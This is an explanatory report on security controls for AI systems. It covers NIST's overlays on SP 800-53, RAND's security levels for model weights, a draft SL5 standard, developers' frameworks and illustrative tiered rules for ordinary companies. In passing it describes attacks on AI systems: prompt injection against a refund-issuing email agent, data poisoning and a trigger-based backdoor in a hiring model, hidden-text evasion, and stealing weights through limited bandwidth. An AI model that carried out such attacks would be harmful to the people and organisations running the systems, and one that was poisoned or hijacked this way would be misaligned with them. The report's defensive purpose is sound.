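In 2023, Ee and colleagues found no catalogue of controls for the most advanced AI comparable to NIST SP 800-53, which lists more than 1,000 for ordinary systems. They argued that this made it harder to find suitable measures, judge whether a company had covered everything and compare developers. OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance have since published catalogues for AI, and NIST is drafting overlays, so part of this criticism is out of date. A company that uses only the AI RMF still has the problem.

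A general framework can also expose gaps that a detailed list would not. In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House. Ee and colleagues compared these with the AI RMF's functions and the stages of a model's development. They concluded that the promises left a lot of room for work on the culture of risk management, reviews before release, and monitoring and incident response afterwards. They might never have considered culture if they had worked from a list of 500 technical controls. A general framework seems to make it easier to see that a whole subject is missing, even if it hides missing details within a subject.

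### A layer between outcome and engineering

Stanley, in *Thoughts on NIST's Draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI*, defends NIST's neutral outcomes. He thinks that wording has to stay useful as products and architectures change, and that security teams, executives, suppliers and auditors benefit from a shared vocabulary. His objection is that teams need help getting from those outcomes to the system in front of them. He proposes a short annex with five common types of generative AI system:

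| Type of system | What needs most attention, according to Stanley |
| --- | --- |
| Assistants that search internal documents | Where content came from, who may see it, and leaks in the answers |
| Assistants that act through tools | Permission for each action, narrowly limited keys, and a log of actions |
| Assistants that browse the web | Isolating untrusted content and acting cautiously when unsure |
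| Assistants that write and run code | Isolation, restricted egress and protection of secrets |
| Systems that work through many steps | Permission at each step, control of memory, and a way to stop the system |

The shop's email assistant acts through tools, so its engineers would start with permissions, keys and logs. But it also reads emails from strangers, so it has much the same problem as an assistant that browses the web. Stanley expects such overlaps and would have the supplier declare every type that applies and explain how the types interact.

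He also wants NIST to define what counts as a rigorous test, because a buyer learns very little from being told that "testing occurred". The supplier would state what it tested, what it claims, what kind of attacker it assumed, which results would count as failure and which later changes would make the results invalid. Suppliers would need the least evidence for systems that mostly read and the most for systems that can take irreversible actions, touch sensitive data or run code. Buyers would receive all this in a short packet, along with the supplier's commitments on logging and incidents and a list of the system's components.

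If two suppliers each provided a packet, the shop could see that one had attempted 500 forbidden refunds in testing and blocked them all, while the other had only "tested for prompt injection". The suppliers would still write their own claims and pass marks, so a well-organised packet could still contain a weak test. Stanley's proposal makes weak criteria visible, which helps buyers who know enough to recognise them.

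Stanley answers the possible objection that it is too early to sort AI systems into types by pointing to the levels of driving automation that SAE, an engineering association, defined while the technology was still changing quickly. SAE has revised the levels and some ambiguity remains, but regulators and buyers had terms they could use in the meantime. The comparison supports naming the types early more than it supports choosing controls for them early, because a label costs less to revise than equipment that companies have already bought.

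### The reply from defenders of general rules

Defenders of the general frameworks can answer most of these complaints. One reply is that lists of attacks and controls cover what people already know. An organisation with clear responsibilities, good access control and working monitoring has some protection against an attack that nobody has described yet. Ee and colleagues make this argument for the AI RMF and add that its outcomes stay relevant as models and threats change. The history of prompt injection since mid-2025 supports this argument.

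Another reason is that people with a checklist may do only what it lists. If a rule requires testing 20 accounts, a busy team tests 20 accounts and stops thinking. Ee and colleagues say that a focus on outcomes should, "if applied well", help organisations avoid this. Precise rules can also be wrong, and then everyone who complies makes the same mistake.

Defenders can also say that critics expect one document to cover what should take several. NIST intended the AI RMF as a base on which others can build guidance for particular industries, not as a complete list of controls. NIST and its partners did this for manufacturing and elections with the older Cybersecurity Framework. In the meantime, a company can use SP 800-53 for the ordinary parts of its system. Stanley argues that AI is not a special case, because teams have always had to interpret SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 (the standard for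 managing information security) for their own systems.

Finally, the organisation often knows best what it will lose by adopting a control. A bank might accept the loss of usefulness that Narisetty and colleagues measured with Progent, but a museum whose assistant answers questions about opening hours has little reason to. A rule that required the same controls of both would waste the museum's money.

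These replies justify general wording in a framework that others will build on, and for attacks that nobody can reliably stop. They are weaker for expired credentials and unsigned files, where the method is familiar and a sensible maximum would suit nearly everyone. They also depend on the reader having the staff to turn an outcome into controls and the honesty to choose demanding ones. A large AI developer probably has the staff, but the shop with the email assistant may have one part-time administrator, and NIST wrote the AI RMF for organisations of that size too.

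## How does an overlay turn a general catalogue into controls for an AI system?

An overlay is meant to turn the outcomes into controls once, for everyone who runs the same kind of system, so a small organisation could avoid much of this work. In August 2025, NIST announced a series of overlays for AI based on SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. By December 2026, the project page had one partial example, which explains how existing controls apply to AI but leaves the reader to choose nearly all the numbers.

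### The catalogue, the baseline and the blanks

SP 800-53 sorts its controls into 20 families, such as access control (AC) and risk assessment (RA). A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds to a base control. For example, SC-05 deals with attacks meant to make a system unavailable, and SC-05(03) adds monitoring for them.

No system needs the whole catalogue. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out three baselines, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An organisation rates the impact separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the highest rating decides the baseline. For an employer's AI system that screens job applicants, one of NIST's own examples, a leak of CVs or tampering with the system's decisions might rate as moderate. An outage might rate as low, because recruiters could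 read the applications themselves for a few days. The system would then get the moderate baseline.

The employer next tailors the baseline. It can drop a control that serves only availability, replace one it can't implement with an equivalent, add others and fill in the blanks in the controls' text. NIST expects a documented reason for each decision. It also acknowledges that its controls "may lack sufficient information for implementation". Organisations can supply the missing detail, but NIST cautions them not to change a control's intent or original wording.

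An overlay does this tailoring for a whole group. According to *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, slides by two NIST staff members (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), any community of interest can write one. The makers of recruitment software could therefore agree, without waiting for NIST, on how often their customers should scan for flaws.

An overlay inherits the assumptions behind the baselines. One is that the organisation has the staff and money to implement the controls, which NIST says may not be true of small businesses. The baselines also don't account for insiders or for advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time. An organisation that faces either probably needs more controls. The SL5 standard, which is also an overlay on SP 800-53, is for AI developers that expect such attackers.

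### How NIST builds an AI overlay

Pillitteri and Vassilev start from the view that AI systems mostly need the same controls as any other software, so an overlay only has to cover the differences. NIST describes three steps in its January 2026 outline for predictive AI, the kind that classifies things or forecasts outcomes from past data.

1. **Map attacks to controls.** NIST takes the attacks in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and looks for controls that would prevent or limit each one. For model poisoning, Pillitteri and Vassilev's slides list eleven candidates, including least privilege, integrity checks on software and controls on suppliers.
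2. **Compare them with the baseline.** NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, and marks which of the mapped controls belong to it.
3. **Tailor the controls to a use case.** NIST can recommend values for the blanks, change a control's wording, add to the explanatory discussion that accompanies it, or suggest related controls.

NIST keeps some of the controls that the baseline already includes and adds notes about AI. This makes sense because an organisation can have a control without applying it to its AI system. The employer may scan its laptops and web servers every week and still overlook the software that reads uploaded CVs. Pillitteri and Vassilev describe a gap analysis for finding such omissions, in which an organisation checks where its existing controls deal with the AI risks and where they don't.

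The overlay assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, which saves large organisations a lot of repetition. A shop with one part-time administrator would have to implement that baseline before the overlay was much use to it. NIST has asked for alternatives to this assumption and says it intends to revisit it.

### The project so far

NIST (2025) released a concept paper for its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project on 14 August 2025. The paper proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. The idea came from feedback at a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. Waters (2025) reported in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* that NIST had promised practical measures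 focused on implementation.

NIST originally hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2025. In January 2026 it published the annotated outline for a workshop and set a new target of releasing two drafts, IR 8605 on the method and IR 8605A on predictive AI, by the third quarter of the fiscal year (April to June 2026). Three more volumes would follow, on generative AI (8605B), developers (8605C) and agents (8605D). NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

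The drafts appear to be late. On 31 May 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* listed the attack taxonomy as the project's only directly related publication. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September had directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As of 2 December 2026, the new project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no draft later than the January outline. Older documents keep the old name, so it helps to search for both when looking for the drafts.

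The engineers behind the shop's email assistant would want 8605B and 8605D, but neither was available on that date, even as an outline.

NIST says the overlays are voluntary. However, Mondaq's legal commentary *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that NIST's security publications have a history of becoming part of contracts and regulators' expectations. A company could therefore be required to follow an overlay, and a customer's auditor could decide whether the company chose reasonable values where NIST left blanks for it to fill in.

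### What the January outline adds

NIST worked through eleven controls in the outline:

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What NIST adds for predictive AI | Attacks NIST links to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Applies it to pipelines, services and AI agents as well as people | Data and model poisoning |
| CM-02, baseline configuration | Yes | Includes machine learning libraries, pipeline settings and model files in the record of the approved set-up | Targeted and model poisoning |
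| CM-04, impact analyses | Yes | Extends the analysis of changes to the data pipeline and the model's behaviour | Evasion |
| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Yes | Suggests when to scan and which AI components to consider | Targeted and model poisoning |
| SA-11(02), threat modelling | No | Has developers keep their list of threats current up to deployment | Data and model poisoning, evasion |
| SA-15(01), quality metrics | No | Expects models to meet the organisation's own metrics before deployment | Evasion |
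| SA-15(08), reuse of threat information | No | Carries lessons from earlier deployments into new ones | Evasion |
| SC-05(03), denial-of-service monitoring | No | Watches for activity outside known thresholds | Model extraction |
| SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | No | Suggests tests for leaks, with a frequency that depends on the data and the system | Model extraction and other privacy attacks |
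| SI-03(08), unauthorised commands | No | Checks incoming data for system commands | Model poisoning |
| SI-04(02), automated monitoring | Yes | Covers use of the datasets and the model, with alert thresholds set by the organisation | Model extraction |

NIST doesn't change the requirement text of any of the eleven controls. It fills in a blank only in RA-05, and even there it leaves the scanning interval to the organisation. Everything else it adds goes into the discussion text.

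The additions are still useful. They mostly specify which components a control applies to, which the catalogue leaves open. An administrator who reads the note on CM-02 will learn to include machine learning libraries and model files in the record of the approved set-up, which they might not have thought to do. But assessors judge an organisation against the completed control and use the discussion only to interpret it. The note on SA-15(01) comes closest to setting a pass mark, because it says that models aren't expected to go into use unless they meet the organisation's metrics. Even so, an organisation whose only metric was "the model runs without errors" would satisfy it.

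The taxonomy has 15 identifiers for specific attacks on predictive AI, and the worked controls cover ten of them. The five they don't cover include backdoor poisoning and energy-latency attacks, which slow a system down. NIST links SC-05(03), the control on denial of service, to model extraction instead of energy-latency attacks. That may just be a mistake in a working document.

NIST says it tailors the controls to two use cases, screening job applicants and predicting machine failures from sensor data, but none of the eleven discussions mentions either. The difference matters for security because the maintenance system reads data from the company's own machines, while the hiring system opens files from strangers. A discussion that applies equally to both can't address the risk those files pose to the employer.

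NIST published the outline as an illustration, with most of the work still to do. It listed 48 more controls that it might include and asked for comments on the structure, the gaps and the level of detail. The proposed form for each control also has space for parameter values and changes to the wording, so a later draft could be much more specific without a new format. But NIST said these examples were meant to show the level of detail it was proposing, so the finished overlays might look much the same if nobody objected.

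### Scanning the hiring system

In NIST's recruitment case, the system reads candidates' CVs, predicts who will succeed and carries out the first round of screening. An attacker could upload a PDF that exploits a flaw in its text-extraction software. If the employer hasn't patched the flaw, the attacker could run code on the server and perhaps reach thousands of CVs, the training data and the model's weights.

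RA-05 is the control for finding such flaws. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, gives the full text in *Risk Assessment*. The text has three blanks: how often to scan, how quickly to repair what the scan finds, and whom to tell. NIST's outline fills only the first. FedRAMP gives no values beside the control, but refers providers to its own rules on detecting and reporting vulnerabilities.

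An AI overlay could fill in all three blanks for applicant screening. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from NIST or any standard.

| Part of the rule | Possible wording | How a team could justify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Component | The software that extracts text from uploads, the machine learning libraries and the program that loads the model | Trace one CV from upload to decision, and list everything that handles it or can change the model |
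| Trigger | Scan before a new version of the model or pipeline goes live, and within 24 hours of news of a flaw in a listed component | Check how soon attackers used earlier flaws in similar software, and whether anyone is on duty at weekends |
| Interval | Scan at least every 7 days | Count the flaws that past scans found after the news alerts had missed them |
| Threshold | The head of recruitment systems repairs flaws rated 9.0 or higher within 3 days, and those rated 7.0 to 8.9 within 14 days, or takes the component offline | Look up how long the last ten updates took to test and install |
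| Evidence | The security lead receives dated scan reports and repair records. Every 90 days, a tester puts a library with a known flaw into a test copy of the system. The control fails if the next scan misses it or if any repair is late | Check how often staff change the scanner's settings, since any change could stop it from seeing a component |

The ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scale from 0 to 10 on which 9.0 and above counts as critical.

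The figures have to make sense together. If the team receives an alert about a critical flaw, it scans within a day and repairs the flaw within another three, so the system is exposed for at most four days after the alert. If the team misses the alert, the weekly scan and three-day repair limit the exposure to ten days. An employer that finds ten days too long can scan more often, but it would gain more by making sure that the team receives the alerts.

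The system's impact rating should also affect the scanning interval. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 RA-5* reproduces NIST's guidance to use this rating in deciding how often and how thoroughly to scan. A high-impact system might need a daily scan, while a monthly one could be enough for the maintenance system, which never opens a stranger's file.

Some employers won't be able to meet the repair deadline. If testing an update properly takes five days, a three-day limit encourages people to skip the testing. Such an employer could instead run the text extractor in an isolated environment with no network access, so that a malicious file can do little harm while the update is being tested. NIST allows such substitutes if the organisation explains in writing why it can't use the original control and how the substitute gives comparable protection.

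NIST links RA-05 to two kinds of poisoning, but scanning offers only partial protection against them. Scanners mostly compare installed software with lists of known flaws. They can find a flaw that might give an attacker access to the training data, but they can't detect whether the data has already been changed.

### Checking each new version of the model

In NIST's case, the employer updates the model after interviews and hires. Suppose an attacker steals a recruiter's password and changes 60 interview results from "rejected" to "hired", all for candidates from the same training college. At the next update the model learns to favour that college, and scanning the software would not reveal the attack because the software has no flaw.

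CM-04 is a better fit. It requires organisations to analyse changes for their effect on security and privacy before making them. NIST notes in the outline that small changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, and extends the analysis to the data pipeline. But it doesn't say what the analysis consists of or what result should stop an update. CM-04 also has no blanks, so an overlay can't make it more specific by filling in a value. It has to change the wording or add a separate specification, such as this one, again with illustrative figures:

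> Before a retrained screening model goes live, the head of recruitment systems has the current and new versions screen the same 2,000 past applications, which the team never uses for training. The update is held for investigation if the two versions disagree on more than 40 applications, or if the new version disagrees with a reference version, approved each January, on more than 100. The security lead signs the result and keeps both sets of decisions, with a list of the training records added since the last update. Every six months, a tester submits a copy of the current model altered to reverse 3 percent of its decisions at random. The control fails if the comparison passes this copy, or if any version in use has no signed result.

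Each retraining triggers a comparison, so the rule needs no fixed interval for the comparison itself. For example, an employer that retrains once a year makes one comparison a year.

To choose the limit of 40, the team needs to know how much the model changes when nothing is wrong. It could retrain the model ten times on data it trusts, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time, and count the disagreements. If the counts fell between 10 and 25, a limit of 40 would rarely delay a legitimate update. If they were often around 60, the limit would block most updates, and staff would soon start approving them without checking. The team would then have to make the training more stable or find another test.

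A small test set can miss a large change. Suppose tampering has reversed 3 percent of the model's decisions, and the team investigates when more than 2 percent of the test applications change. The team would miss the tampering less than 1 percent of the time with 2,000 applications, but more than a quarter of the time with 200. The larger set is easy to justify because past applications take little work to reuse, provided that the employer may lawfully keep the CVs long enough to do so.

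Comparing each update with the January reference version helps catch an attacker who makes small changes over many months. Someone who changed only 30 of the 2,000 decisions at each monthly update would stay under the limit of 40, but after a year up to 360 decisions, or 18 percent, could be different. With the limit of 100 changes from the January version, the team would notice in the fourth month if the changes kept adding up. Hiring needs also change over a year for legitimate reasons, so the rule calls for an investigation rather than automatic rejection.

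This test would miss a well-made backdoor. Suppose the poisoned records taught the model to pass anyone who mentions a certain made-up certificate. If none of the 2,000 applications mentions it, the two versions could agree on every one. To guard against such a backdoor, the employer would need other controls, such as limits on who can edit interview results and a record of every edit. NIST lists data provenance (SR-04) as a control for possible inclusion.

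The test set also needs examples of evasion, the attack that NIST links to CM-04. An applicant might copy phrases from the job advertisement into a CV in white text, which the software can read but a recruiter can't see. The team could add 100 CVs with hidden text and investigate whenever the new version passes more of them than the old one did. This would show when an update had made the model more vulnerable to a known trick. It wouldn't prove that the model resists evasion, and it would miss a trick that works equally well on both versions.

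NIST's recruitment case includes models that a supplier hosts in the cloud, on servers the employer can't scan. The employer can rely on the supplier's scanning as an inherited control, but it needs to see the results, and NIST leaves it to the employer to decide whether the protection is good enough for the risk. The employer can more easily compare versions itself, since it only needs a way to submit 2,000 applications and read the decisions. But the comparison depends on the supplier announcing each update and providing the new version for testing before it replaces the old one, so the contract should require both.

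## What would tiered guidance have to contain?

The sample rule for the hiring system required the employer to scan it at least every seven days. That may suit a retailer with a few thousand CVs on file. A company that recruits engineers for weapons programmes could run the same software, but a week between scans could be far too long because a foreign intelligence service might want its list of applicants. An overlay with one set of values would probably be wrong for one of these employers. Tiered guidance offers several sets of values, from light to strict, and specifies which set each organisation should use.

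### The parts of a usable tier

Tiered guidance has to name the attacker that each tier should stop, or the loss it should prevent. Suppose a guide offers the two employers "standard" and "enhanced" security, and the only difference is that enhanced employers scan every day. Neither employer could choose sensibly without knowing what the extra scanning is for. If the guide says the standard tier is meant to stop criminals who try the same attack on thousands of companies, the weapons recruiter can see that it needs something else.

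The guide also needs a rule for deciding which tier applies. The rule should depend on a fact that the personnel department can establish quickly and an outsider can check, such as whether any applicant needs a security clearance. "Choose enhanced if your data is sensitive" leaves room for argument, because any employer could consider its CVs somewhat sensitive.

The controls then have to change in ways that hinder the stronger attacker. Daily scans find known flaws sooner, but an intelligence service may use flaws that nobody has reported. The enhanced tier needs a different kind of control, such as opening CVs on machines with no network connection. The tests should get harder too. A tester might start with a stolen password in the standard tier and with an administrator's access in the enhanced one.

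Finally, the guidance has to say what triggers a move to a higher tier. If the retailer wins a contract to run shops on military bases, it may start screening applicants with security clearances. If the guidance called for only a yearly review of the retailer's tier, those applicants' names could stay under the weaker controls for eleven months. It would be better for the retailer to move up before the first such application arrives, if it can put the new controls in place in time.

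### Five levels for model weights

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, defined the best-known tiers in AI security (RAND, 2024). Its five security levels are for protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft, and each level corresponds to a class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures added at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, least privilege |
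| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a management system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying harder, approval by several people, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, trial attempts to steal the weights |
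| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights, supervised access for everyone, no way to recover a lost key |

Confidential computing uses chips that isolate data from the rest of the machine while processing it. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has everything from SL1 to SL3.

RAND chose the level for each measure based on which attackers it was needed against. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing a password to an armed break-in. It then interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and people from national security agencies, and asked them to estimate how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A measure against a method generally went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight of the 38 methods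 were probably infeasible for the attackers at SL1 to SL3 but feasible for states, so a company that expects only criminals can leave out the defences against those eight.

The levels also show how one control can become stronger from tier to tier. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of getting through each layer, one attempt in 100 would get through two layers, and one in 10,000 would get through four. These odds hold only if the layers are independent, which they would not be if, for example, an administrator recruited by a foreign state could switch off three of the four.

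Other differences between levels are harder to test. In the summary tables, software updates are "moderately frequent" at SL1, "frequent" at SL2 and "very frequent" at SL3, with details in an appendix. An assessor couldn't tell from these adjectives alone whether a company was at SL1 or SL3.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed more at each level above. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the attackers at SL5. Some insisted on limiting access to the weights to the low tens of people, which the list of twelve in version 5 of the earlier example would satisfy, while others thought such a small number unnecessary or unworkable. The top levels are therefore informed proposals that still need testing. RAND says the measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it concluded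 in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible".

RAND names attackers, measures and some tests, but deliberately doesn't say which models need which level. A company could read the report and still not know whether its next model needs SL2 or SL4, or what should move the model to a higher level.

The levels also cover only theft, and an attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data without stealing the weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that nobody has defined comparable security levels for this kind of tampering. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to the techniques and know-how behind better models. These are harder to protect than weights because a researcher can reveal them in a conversation at a conference. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict where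 its researchers travel and whom they talk to.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques. A supplier that claims to be "at SL4" should therefore say which asset the claim covers.

### A draft standard for the top level

The most detailed attempt at a single tier is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published in March 2026 as a preliminary draft (version 0.1). They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a project that includes security staff from leading AI companies. The goal is for these companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

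The draft describes its attacker precisely, as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything publicly known. They spend years on the task, with a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The main case it considers is a company close to fully automating its AI research, since a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage its models.

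This SP 800-53 overlay covers only the measures that take longest to arrange, such as special buildings, chips and staff vetting, and leaves most ordinary controls to existing government baselines for high-security systems.

Suppose such an attacker has secretly taken over a server that holds a model's weights. In an ordinary data centre, the server could send the weights out over the internet. Under the SL5 draft, the server sits in a weight enclave, an isolated part of a network that itself has no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single site and contains only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training and running the model. Only tested and signed code may run there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and staff have to use encrypted disks to move anything too large for that limit.

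The attacker might instead tap a cable between two of the company's sites. Traffic on that cable passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so a hidden flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the data. Each device must be validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic equipment.

Recruiting an employee may be easier. The company sorts every job into one of five vetting levels and checks people again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. But private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues say companies may need the government's help.

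That is one of three major problems the draft leaves open. The second is that nobody can yet reliably detect poisoned data or other malicious inputs from a sophisticated attacker. The draft has companies hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening, but a good enough attack would pass. The third is that even several encryption devices may not secure a long-distance connection against such an attacker. If they can't, data would have to travel between sites on disks, and companies may be unable to train one model across distant sites.

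Suitable chips may not be ready in time either. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can protect their memory from the rest of the computer without relying on the main processor. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on that processor for this protection, and manufacturers generally exclude physical attacks from their security claims.

### Which blanks the draft fills

The draft contains 43 controls and enhancements. NIST's text for seven of them has no blanks, and the other 36 divide almost evenly:

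| Treatment of the blanks | Controls | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives at least one value | 19 | Use encryption devices from at least two suppliers (SC-29); review access agreements annually (PS-6) |
| Leaves every blank open | 17 | How often to test for leaks (SC-7(10)); which actions need two people's approval (AC-3(2)); how often to review suppliers (SR-6) |
| Has no blanks to fill | 7 | An insider threat programme (PM-12); protection against tampering (SR-9) |

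This is much more specific than NIST's January outline, which filled a blank in only one of its eleven controls. Most of the values specify which component a control applies to. For example, the draft requires double-door entry chambers at every entrance to a protected area. Only four of the 19 values, three on staff and the one on encryption devices, include a number or an interval.

The count slightly understates how specific the draft is, because some details appear only in the guidance beside a control. For example, NIST's control on checking that a machine has started up safely has a blank for the components it covers. The draft doesn't fill it in, but the guidance applies the control to AI chips. The guidance also requires racks in the enclaves to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

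The most important missing number is the speed limit on data leaving an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues have each company set it low enough to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and list the exact threshold as an open question. An attacker could copy 2 terabytes of weights in under 19 days at 10 megabits per second, but would need about five years at 100 kilobits per second. A company could claim to have a hardware limit at either speed, although only the slower one would seriously delay an attacker who is willing to spend years.

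A single number for every company wouldn't work, because models differ in size. A standard could give a formula:

> maximum rate = size of the smallest useful copy of the weights ÷ shortest acceptable time to steal it

The smallest useful copy matters because an attacker may be able to compress the weights, and halving their size halves the time needed to transfer them. An assessor could check the calculation and then measure the connection. The company would still have to choose the time, but anyone who read its answer could judge whether three weeks was enough.

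A low limit also restricts legitimate work. At 100 kilobits per second, roughly 2,000 words of text could leave the enclave each second, which might be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

Some of the values the draft does give may also change. It requires the 100-decibel racks, but its appendix asks whether a weaker specification would do and whether Level 3 encryption devices are good enough for the attacker the draft describes.

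Each company decides which models the draft covers by setting its own capability thresholds. A company with a very high threshold could adopt the standard without applying it to any model. Timing also matters, because chip designers have to add security features before a chip goes into production. If an enclave takes three years to build and the company starts when a model crosses the threshold, the model may spend three years under weaker protection. A tier this demanding needs an early trigger for starting the work and a later one by which it must be finished.

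### What AI developers publish

AI developers' own frameworks mostly contain triggers. A company tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. In 2024, RAND found that such policies lacked concrete plans for security. The policies described below date from 2025, and companies revise them often, so the current text may differ.

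Google DeepMind used the RAND levels by name, so outsiders can look up the expected measures and argue about whether they are enough. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, objects that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Google DeepMind did recommend higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

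OpenAI's framework had two thresholds, High and Critical. Nevo says the framework did not commit the company to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo led the RAND study and wants companies to use the study's levels, but readers can check this claim against the published framework.

Anthropic applied the third of its own AI Safety Levels to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It announced more than 100 security controls, including early limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, but did not claim that this level would stop the most capable states. It disclosed the kinds of control it used but not the actual rate limit, so outsiders couldn't work out how long it would take to steal the weights.

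The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, instead requires companies that sign its safety and security chapter to state which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders and outsiders without state backing, which roughly matches SL3. The code defines no levels above that minimum. It lists measures such as a register of every place that holds the weights and background checks on people who could reach them, but a company can use alternatives if they achieve the same objectives. Companies report to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries.

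In all four cases, outsiders can read a company's promise but usually can't check whether the company has kept it. For example, they can't see whether two people approve each transfer of the weights. A lack of reported thefts wouldn't prove that a company had kept its promise either. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies can't publish every detail without helping attackers, but they could let an independent tester try to steal the weights, then publish the date, the result and which attacker the tester imitated.

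### A ladder for ordinary companies

Most companies rent a chatbot or adapt an existing model, and don't hold the weights of an advanced one. The RAND levels don't cover most of the ways these uses can go wrong. OWASP's three AISVS levels are closer to what these companies need, but don't specify many of the values. The table below sketches a fuller version, with illustrative figures.

| | Tier 1: hosted chatbot | Tier 2: model trained on customer data | Tier 3: agent with payment rights |
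| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | The chatbot reads only text the company has already published, and can't use tools | The company fine-tunes a model on customer data, or lets one read customer records | An agent can move money without a person approving each payment |
| Attacker and stake | A prankster or opportunist who wants to take over the chatbot and embarrass the company | A criminal or employee who wants customers' details | A criminal who earns money from every successful attack |
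| Main controls | One named owner; a second login factor for administrators | Tier 1, plus: remove account numbers before training; let at most 5 people read the data; review that list every 90 days | Tier 1, and Tier 2 where the agent uses customer data, plus: ordinary software limits payments to $100 each and $1,000 a day across all agents; the owner checks the payment log every morning from Monday to Friday |
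| Test | Every year, try to log in as an administrator with only a password. Any success is a failure | Before each release, add 20 invented customers to the training data, then prompt the model 5,000 times to reveal them. Any leak is a failure | Every 30 days, send the payment software 50 forbidden requests, including small payments that together exceed the daily limit. Any payment beyond a limit is a failure |
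| Move up | Before the chatbot can read customer data or make payments | Before the model can make payments | Get an outside assessment before raising the daily limit above $10,000 |

A museum whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours belongs in Tier 1 and could meet every requirement in an afternoon. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on letters to patients belongs in Tier 2. The shop's email assistant, which can issue refunds, belongs in Tier 3.

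The limits in Tier 3 let a company work out how much it could lose. If a hijacked agent starts paying a criminal just after the check on Friday morning, it could use up the daily limit on Friday, Saturday, Sunday and early Monday before anyone notices, and the company would lose at most $4,000. A company that couldn't afford this could lower the limit or have someone check the log at weekends. The calculation wouldn't work for stolen data, so the agent may also need the controls from Tier 2.

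The Tier 2 test can miss leaks because a model is more likely to reveal text that appears many times in its training data. An invented customer's record that appears once may stay hidden while a real record that appears 50 times leaks. The team should repeat some of the invented records as often as the most frequent real ones. If a company lets a hosted model read customer records but never trains a model on them, this test doesn't apply. The company could instead log in as one customer and try to get the records of 20 others.

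This shows the limits of a single scale. One scale works well for weights because each class of attacker in the RAND scheme can do everything the weaker classes can, but the risks to ordinary companies can't be ranked so easily. A leak from the clinic could do far more harm than a café's agent that spends $50 a week on milk, even though the café's agent is in the higher tier. A better guide might give each system one level for the data it can reach and another for the actions it can take. The clinic would then be high on data and low on actions, and the café the reverse. That would be fairer, but harder for a small company to use than three columns.

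### Firms that place themselves too low

One objection to tiers is that companies will choose the lowest one they can defend. They have good reasons to. Nevo points out that an AI company suffers only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and that it falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. Similarly, if a shop's AI assistant leaks customers' details, the customers suffer much of the harm.

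A rule based on plain facts, like the one about security clearances, makes this harder. For example, an inspector can check an agent's settings to see whether it can make payments.

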